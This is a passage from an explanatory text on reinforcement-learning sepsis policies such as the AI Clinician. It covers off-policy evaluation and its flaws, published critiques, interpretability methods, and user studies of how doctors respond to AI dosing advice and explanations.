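5. They counted how often patients in each state who received each treatment moved to each other state, and converted the counts into probabilities. They left out transitions seen fewer than five times, to keep the policy to treatments that doctors used fairly often.

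They then computed a policy by *policy iteration*, which starts with a random policy, works out the expected return of each action in each state, switches every state to its best action, and repeats until the policy stops changing. With 750 states, a computer can do this exactly, so the resulting policy is optimal for the model. Whether it is good for patients depends on whether the model's states and probabilities are right.

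The clustering involves chance, so Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions and kept the one that looked best on the validation patients. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units, using hospital deaths because the 90-day outcome wasn't available. They estimated the policy's value at 84.5 and the doctors' at 56.9. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the second database received vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and would have received them 30 per cent of the time under its policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. Komorowski and colleagues call for clinical trials before any use.

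### What the random forests could show

The finished policy is a table with 750 rows, each giving a pair of doses. To interpret it, Komorowski and colleagues fitted *random forests*, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Some forests predicted from a patient's variables whether doctors had given a drug, and others predicted whether the AI Clinician would recommend it. They then ranked the variables by how much each contributed to the predictions, and concluded that the policy was "clinically interpretable" and relied mainly on sensible variables.

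A forest fitted to the AI Clinician's recommendations is a coarse surrogate for the policy, because it predicts only whether the policy gives a drug, not how much. The forest's ranking of inputs, like a saliency map, shows which ones matter but not how the policy uses them. Suppose one policy gives vasopressors only when blood pressure is low, and another gives them only when it isn't, so that it withholds them from patients in shock. Forests fitted to the two policies would rank blood pressure equally high, because each policy gives the drug exactly when the other doesn't.

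The ranking could therefore have exposed a policy that depended on something irrelevant, but not one that used sensible variables in the wrong way. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) make a similar objection in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They imagine a policy that copies the doctors, except that it withdraws treatment from patients with many other illnesses. The analysis would identify those illnesses as important, which sounds reasonable.

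Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reply in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this is the information they wanted: which variables lead to a decision, whether to give a drug or to withhold it. They agree that the method can't explain the treatment of an individual patient. Their reply describes the method fairly but does not answer the objection. The rankings for the doctors and the AI can differ because the forests predict different decisions, so Jeter and colleagues are wrong to claim that the rankings should be essentially identical.

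### Estimating a return without treating anyone

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating a policy's return from data that a different policy produced. The AI Clinician's evaluation used *weighted importance sampling*, which averages the patients' recorded outcomes but gives more weight to patients who were treated as the agent would have treated them:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_D(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

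Here $G_i$ is patient $i$'s return, $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi_D$ is the doctors' policy, estimated from how often they chose each treatment in each state. If the agent always picks the same treatment in a given state, a patient's weight becomes 0 if the doctors chose differently even once. Komorowski and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the agent follows its recommendation 99 per cent of the time and does something else otherwise.

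Consider three patients who each needed two decisions between two treatments, and doctors who choose each treatment half the time. A match multiplies the weight by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and a mismatch multiplies it by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Ignoring the discount, the results are:

| Patient | Doctors' choices that match the agent's | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Both | 3.9204 | 100 (survived) |
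| Second | One | 0.0396 | −100 (died) |
| Third | Neither | 0.0004 | −100 (died) |

The estimated value is (392.04 − 3.96 − 0.04) / 3.9604 = 98, although two of the three patients died and their average return was −33. The first patient carries 99 per cent of the weight. If she had died and the others had lived, the estimate would have been −98. (An unweighted version of the method divides by the number of patients, which gives 129 here, more than any patient can earn.)

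Such accidents average out with enough patients, but long treatments require a very large number. If doctors match the agent half the time, they match it on all of 13 decisions for about one patient in 8,000. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured this with a policy they had learned from the same Boston database. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had any weight. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment left only 167 patients with any weight.

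The method also assumes that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. If a doctor withholds vasopressors because a patient looks better than the measurements indicate, and nobody records that impression, the patient's survival will count as evidence for withholding the drug. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) still describes this as the field's core problem: the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons the records only partly capture.

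The AI Clinician's score of 84.5 is probably too high. Records in the Boston data average about 14 steps, and a survivor's reward at the fourteenth step is worth 100 × 0.99¹³, or 87.8. If the other hospitals' records were about as long, a score of 84.5 would imply a death rate of only about 2 per cent, compared with the actual rate of 16.4 per cent in those hospitals. Better dosing of two familiar drugs is unlikely to prevent almost nine in ten deaths, so the estimate probably rests on unusually healthy patients.

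The comparison with the doctors was also less stable than the headline result suggests. Komorowski and colleagues kept one AI policy fixed and re-estimated the doctors' policy from 500 different clusterings. The AI's lower confidence limit exceeded the doctors' upper limit in 66.4 per cent of the clusterings.

### The policy that never treats anyone

The 2018 paper also compares against a policy of giving no drugs to anyone. Jeter and colleagues point out that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. Gottesman and colleagues likewise found that, with one of their estimators, never treating anyone scored higher than every other policy they tried. The only patients who match such a policy are those who received neither drug, and they tend to be the least ill.

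Jeter and colleagues argue that the AI Clinician benefits in the same way. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score but barely affects the score of an agent that would have treated the patient differently. Komorowski and colleagues reply that the zero-drug policy is a special case. They say that if the AI Clinician's score came from a bias towards untreated patients, it would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than the doctors gave. This rules out a simple bias towards no treatment. But the patients whose doctors happened to agree with the AI at every step could still have been healthier than the rest, and the AI's choice of drugs isn't enough to determine whether they were.

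The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the AI's has a similar weakness. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended by their own policy, and got the expected U shape, with the fewest deaths at a gap of zero. Policies that chose doses at random or never treated anyone also produced a U shape. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so large gaps are associated with more deaths whatever the policy recommends. Three of the AI Clinician's creators, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, co-wrote this critique. In their reply to Jeter, they add that a patient who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match.

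Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended target for hours while their agent advised no treatment. This is weak evidence about the original system because they used 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, and hourly steps instead of four-hour ones. Komorowski and colleagues object to these changes and to the choice of a single patient.

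Still, Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their own learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm gave higher ratings to options that doctors had rarely or never tried. The AI Clinician's ban on rare transitions is meant to prevent this. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues report that doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, nearly a third, they had chosen it 5 per cent of the time or less.

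The dispute about four-hour steps concerns how they represent a patient's state. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and a doctor can restore it with a vasopressor. The averaged record may then show normal pressure and a vasopressor, and an agent could learn from it to give the drug to people who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is coarse and call it a compromise with the available data. Researchers were still working on the question six years later, in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025).

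Small choices in defining the states can change most of the treatments a policy recommends. Gottesman and colleagues grouped the same patients into 100 clusters five times, changing only the random starting point, and learned a policy from each grouping. The later policies agreed with the first on 26 per cent of treatments. Readers would therefore learn little about the other policies from a faithful explanation of one. The policies could all be equally good, but the evaluation methods were too imprecise to determine this.

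### Later evaluations

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran 17,550 evaluations on the Boston sepsis data to test how much the results depend on the method. They compared learned policies with crude ones, because an estimator is suspect if it ranks a crude policy above the doctors' treatment. In the results below, the reward subtracts a risk score at every step and a further 1 if the patient dies, so returns closer to 0 are better. The doctors' actual return was −4.39.

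| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Maximum dose for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Network trained to copy the doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| DQN | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| CQL, a cautious form of Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |

Random dosing scores higher than the doctors under the first estimator. The second estimator combines importance weights with a learned model of the returns. Under it, every policy in the table scores well above the doctors, and giving every patient the maximum dose ranks second, behind DQN. DQN's treatments had little in common with the doctors', scoring 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while the network trained to copy the doctors scored 0.31. Luo and colleagues also tried correcting the estimated probabilities of the doctors' choices, but some crude policies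 still scored higher than the doctors.

These results don't show that DQN or the AI Clinician would harm patients. Luo and colleagues found that CQL did better than the copying network on nearly every measure for some groups of patients, which they consider promising. But if an estimator scores random dosing above trained doctors' decisions, a high score for a learned policy is poor evidence that the policy is good.

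Recent work on readable sepsis policies faces the same difficulty. In *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*, Kumar, Saran and colleagues (2026) report "high treatment accuracy" for their system on two hospital databases. Measuring accuracy would require knowing the right treatments, but hospital records contain only the treatments that doctors gave and what happened next. Matching those treatments shows only how closely the system follows the doctors.

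*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts by fitting decision trees to doctors' decisions. It then derives candidate policies from the trees and compares them with policies from reinforcement learning, using 11,482 sepsis patients in one of its two tests. Staying near existing practice should make the estimates more reliable, because more patients will have received the treatment the policy recommends. This follows the advice of Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, a group of critics and creators of the AI Clinician, who wrote in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) that records are most useful for refining existing practice. The drawback is that the easiest policies to evaluate are those that change practice the least. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026)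 extends the approach of choosing policies by their estimated value to language models.

### Doctors as an imperfect reference

Even if the estimates are unreliable, how often a policy agrees with doctors is a poor way to judge it. Just as many patients would die under a policy that copied doctors perfectly. Doctors also vary widely in how they treat sepsis, so no policy can agree with all of them.

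Jeter and colleagues argue that two-thirds of the patients did not need the AI's advice because they never received vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues answer that this argument treats doctors' decisions as the gold standard, when some of those patients might have done better with a low dose. They cite a 2019 randomised trial in which giving vasopressors earlier brought shock under control more often. Jeter and colleagues also say that giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure would be universally regarded as harmful, while Komorowski and colleagues say that the right time to start is unsettled. A perfectly faithful tree might include the rule "pressure normal, give a low dose", and the two groups would judge the rule in opposite ways.

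A patient's outcome also doesn't show whether the AI's advice was right. Treatment affects survival on average, but *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) calls its effect on any one patient "largely unknowable". A patient who died after receiving the treatment the AI recommended might have died anyway.

Researchers have tried other standards. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a study of how doctors respond to such advice, experts rated the possible treatments for each case, and the highest-rated one counted as optimal. These ratings are more considered than decisions made during a busy shift, but they are still medical opinion. The project described in the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* used a specification, a set of safety rules written by intensive-care experts. The team compared how often the AI and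 human doctors would have broken these rules, then changed the reward in training to make the agent safer. Such rules can catch dangerous doses, but a policy that obeys all of them may still save no additional lives.

### What a trial would add

A randomised trial assigns patients to one of two treatments by chance. Both groups then have about the same share of sicker patients, including those who are sicker in ways nobody recorded, so a difference in deaths beyond what chance would produce can be attributed to the treatment. The comparison includes every patient in the trial, even those whose doctors would have disagreed with the AI.

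The AI Clinician has moved towards such a trial in stages. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) is the protocol for a passive evaluation, in which the doctors on duty did not see the system's recommendations. According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, this allows the recommendations to be compared with the actual decisions. The comparison measures agreement and can reveal technical faults and alarming doses, but it can't show which choice was better.

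The next stage, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, would run the system at the bedside in four intensive care units. A 2026 copy of its registry entry lists the study as not yet enrolling. The study would have 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients, and would test whether the system can work in real time, in preparation for a large randomised trial. It is far too small to detect an effect on survival, since by the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in mortality from 20 to 18 per cent takes about 6,000 patients in each group.

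Other trials can test parts of the AI Clinician's policy without using the system. *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation* is the protocol for a trial that randomly assigns patients to early vasopressors with restricted fluids, or to more fluid first and vasopressors later if needed. The first strategy resembles what the AI Clinician recommends on average. A good result for that strategy would support the policy's general direction, but not the particular doses in the 750 rows of its table.

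Even a successful trial of the AI Clinician would leave its optimality gap unknown, because another policy might save more lives. Doctors in the trial would also be free to ignore the system's advice, so the result would depend on when they chose to follow it.

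## Whether people mistake a clear explanation for a good agent

Someone who reads an explanation of an agent often has to make a decision afterwards, such as whether to follow the agent's advice. Researchers run user studies to find out how explanations affect people, but the studies ask people different questions. Suppose a study shows people the faithful tree for the delivery robot, "at the fork, go right":

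| Question to the reader | What the experimenter needs to mark the answer |
|---|---|
| What will the robot do at the fork? | The robot's action |
| How much do you trust the robot, from 1 to 5? | Nothing, because no rating is right or wrong by itself |
| Does the robot take the better route? | The rewards for both routes |

Almost everyone would get the first question right, including people who hadn't noticed that the robot loses 4 on every trip. A trust rating of 5 is too high for this robot but reasonable for one that goes left, so ratings are hard to interpret unless the experimenter knows how good the robot is. Only the last question is about correctness, and nobody can mark its answers without knowing that the left route gives 10.

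### Predicting an action

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had taken a course in AI. At each of 14 decision points in a strategy game, they predicted which object an agent would choose. The explanations were saliency maps and *reward bars*, which show the future score the agent predicts.

Reward bars can help people predict an agent and still mislead them about how well it acts. At the fork, the robot estimates 6 for going right and 0 for going left, the 0 being there because it has never gone left. Anyone who saw those two bars would correctly predict that the robot goes right, but they might also conclude that right is the better route.

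Two studies of decision trees asked people to work out the tree's action. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* tested 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and Qian and colleagues tested 50 people. Each study used a tree copied from a PPO agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man, and each person answered four questions. One question in the later study gives the values of three features: 6,892.5 for feature 12, 765.0 for feature 4 and 6,187.5 for feature 2. With the tree from the 2025 study, the solution is:

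1. Feature 12 is below 14,173.3, so go left.
2. Feature 4 is below 2,304.7, so go left.
3. Feature 2 is below 6,694.6, so go left and choose action 7.

The features are numbers that a network computes from the screen, and they have no stated meaning. Someone could therefore answer every question correctly without knowing whether action 7 takes Ms. Pac-Man away from a ghost or into one. Both studies also score answers against the tree's action, not the agent's, so a person with a perfect score would still mispredict the agent wherever the tree does.

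(The 50 people may have worked with the older tree. The tree that Qian and colleagues print for this agent begins by testing feature 13, and none of their four questions gives a value for feature 13.)

Neither paper's main text gives the number of correct answers or the average trust rating. Qian and colleagues present the answers and ratings only as charts.

### Trust in a single tree

After the four questions, people in both studies rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5, where 5 meant they would fully rely on its decisions. The SILVER paper concludes that its method increases users' trust, but everyone rated the same tree and nobody rated an agent without one, so the design can't show an increase. Both papers also describe a task in which people compare clips of the network and the tree playing, but the measures they define cover only the tree.

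To show whether the tree deserved a high average rating, a study would have to include agents of different quality. Qian and colleagues had a suitable bad one, the A2C agent that chose action 8 in every recorded state of Ms. Pac-Man. Its tree is a single leaf that anyone can read without error. If people had trusted that tree as much as the other tree, or more because it was so simple, they would have mistaken a clear explanation for a good agent.

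Qian and colleagues also used a language model to put the surrogates' decisions into words, naming Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example. For the leaf where the agent took the same action in 99.7 per cent of states, the explanation uses the term "classification confidence" for this percentage and describes the agent as identifying a "high-certainty scenario". But the percentage measures only how consistently the agent chose the action. The delivery robot goes right 100 per cent of the time, and a reader told that it does so with high certainty could easily think that right was the better choice. The 50 people saw the tree but not these explanations, so the study doesn't measure how such wording affects trust.

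### Two Breakout agents, one with a planted flaw

Greydanus and colleagues asked people to judge agents, and they knew which agents were flawed because they had created the flaw themselves. They added pixels containing hints, which some agents could copy while ignoring the game. The control agents saw random pixels instead, so they could not do this. By the end of training, all the agents scored at least as well as human players.

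The researchers then surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students first watched videos of two agents playing Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. One agent relied on the hints and the other was a control, and their play looked nearly identical. The students then watched the same videos with saliency maps. After each pair of videos, they said which agent had the more robust strategy. Converted from percentages, the answers were:

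| Answer | Videos alone | Videos with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent | 11 | 18 |
| The agent that relied on hints | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

The students also said what each agent mainly looked at. From the videos alone, 21 of the 31 thought the hint-reading agent relied on the ball. With the maps, 21 said it relied on the hint pixels. Students who changed their minds generally wrote that they did so after seeing the first agent attend to "the green dots".

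The maps seem to have helped people detect a bad agent, but the evidence is weak. All the students saw the plain videos first, and some might have improved on a second viewing even without maps. If the 26 students who chose an agent in the second round had all been guessing, there would have been about a 4 per cent chance that 18 or more chose the control. A study that showed the maps to one group and plain videos to another would need about 75 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a difference this large. Other studies are even smaller. *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a pilot with nine people, so one person's answer changes the result by 11 percentage points.

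The experimenters could mark the students' answers because they had planted the flaw. Both agents scored well in the game, so the scores couldn't settle which answer was right. But the experimenters knew that one agent had learned to read the hints and would lose its guide if someone removed them. The question was about robustness in this sense. If the standard had been reward in the game with hints, the hint-reading agent might have been just as good as the control, and choosing it would not have been a mistake.

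The planted flaw was also unusually easy to recognise, because anyone who knows Breakout knows that dots at the top of the screen have nothing to do with hitting the ball. Nobody planted the flaw in the Pong agents that followed the enemy's paddle, and their maps highlighted the same objects a good player would watch. The students' success with the dots is therefore weak evidence that they would have caught the Pong flaw.

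### Explaining a known failure

Researchers can also start with an agent they know to be weak and use an explanation to look for the cause. Greydanus and colleagues did this with agents that never reached human scores in three Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps suggested that several partly trained agents were tracking the corridors, whose appearance changes as the player eats the dots, and not the ghosts. So the researchers checked the reward and found that being caught by a ghost gave zero instead of a penalty. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent focused on distant mountains when it should have been watching the car ahead.

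These are plausible diagnoses, but the scores had already shown that the agents played badly. The map of the strong Pong agent also left out the approaching ball, although that agent nearly always won. Someone who had seen only the maps could have concluded that the Pong agent didn't notice the ball and that the Enduro agent was good at navigating by landmarks. To confirm that the Ms. Pac-Man agent played badly because it didn't attend to ghosts, someone would have to change the agent or its training and see whether it played better.

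### Dosing advice with and without an explanation

The user studies of sepsis treatment involve people with real expertise. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested 86 intensive-care doctors on advice from the AI Clinician. Each doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients on a computer, the first four of them for practice. The other 12 came from a set of 24 and were divided among four conditions:

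- The doctor saw only the patient's data.
- The doctor also saw the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients.
- The doctor also saw the AI's recommended doses.
- The doctor saw the AI's recommended doses with an explanation.

The researchers compared the doses that different doctors chose for the same patient. The table gives the average change from the first condition.

| Added information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
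|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses and an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Both forms of AI advice had a statistically significant effect, while the other doctors' doses did not. Adding an explanation made almost no difference. These averages ignore the direction of a change, so an increase of 50 ml counts the same as a decrease of 50 ml.

The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for the state the AI Clinician had assigned, one of 750. This helps explain why the system chose that state but not why it recommends a particular dose there, so a doctor couldn't use it to check the dose. Some of the doctors said the listed measurements didn't seem physiologically plausible as reasons. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the recommendation alone may already have had as much influence as any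 advice could have.

On a scale from 1 to 5, doctors in training rated the explanations' usefulness 2.22 on average, and senior doctors rated it 1.97. These ratings didn't correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained advice, so a rating can be a poor guide even to whether an explanation influenced someone.

The experiment could measure only influence, because the right dose was not known. If the explanations had doubled the change in dose, that could have been good or bad for the patients.

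### When the advice is known to be bad

Nagendran and colleagues review earlier experiments that did include bad advice or bad explanations. In a test of 50 general practitioners, only 10 per cent rejected wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In a study of antidepressant choice, explanations didn't protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. In an experiment outside medicine, people changed their answers more when the AI's advice came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation made no difference. This experiment comes closest to showing that an explanation can raise trust regardless of its quality, but it didn't vary the quality of the AI.

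In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, the same team (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) then recorded where 19 intensive-care doctors looked while they treated a mannequin in a hospital simulation suite. The doctors prescribed doses, saw a sepsis treatment recommendation from a fictional AI, and could then change their minds. The team had made some recommendations safe and others unsafe. Every recommendation came with four explanations: similar training examples, the difference in expected return between actions, predicted mortality and the most important measurements.

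The doctors looked at the AI's screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample this small. The doctors nevertheless rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and their rating of each explanation didn't correlate with how much they looked at it.

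After seeing the advice, the doctors chose vasopressor doses that differed from it by an average of 0.30 units when it was unsafe and 0.04 units when it was safe. This suggests that they often resisted the unsafe doses, but those doses may have been further from the doctors' own choices to begin with. Nobody saw the advice without the explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped.

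*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a 2025 simulation that also used safe and unsafe advice, found that doctors changed a dose in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. That figure alone doesn't show whether the changes were helpful or harmful.

A much larger experiment from October 2026 did score the decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* gave 228 American critical-care physicians six difficult cases of a kind the AI tended to handle badly. Always following its recommendations would have produced an optimal treatment in 31.8 per cent of decisions. Physicians who saw the plain recommendations chose an optimal treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, so they must have overruled much of the bad advice. Those who received less prescriptive advice chose one 42.9 per cent of the time.

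The study compared forms of advice, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adding an explanation. Its results suggest that a definite recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. If so, even a wrong recommendation can be useful to someone who knows enough medicine to disagree with it.
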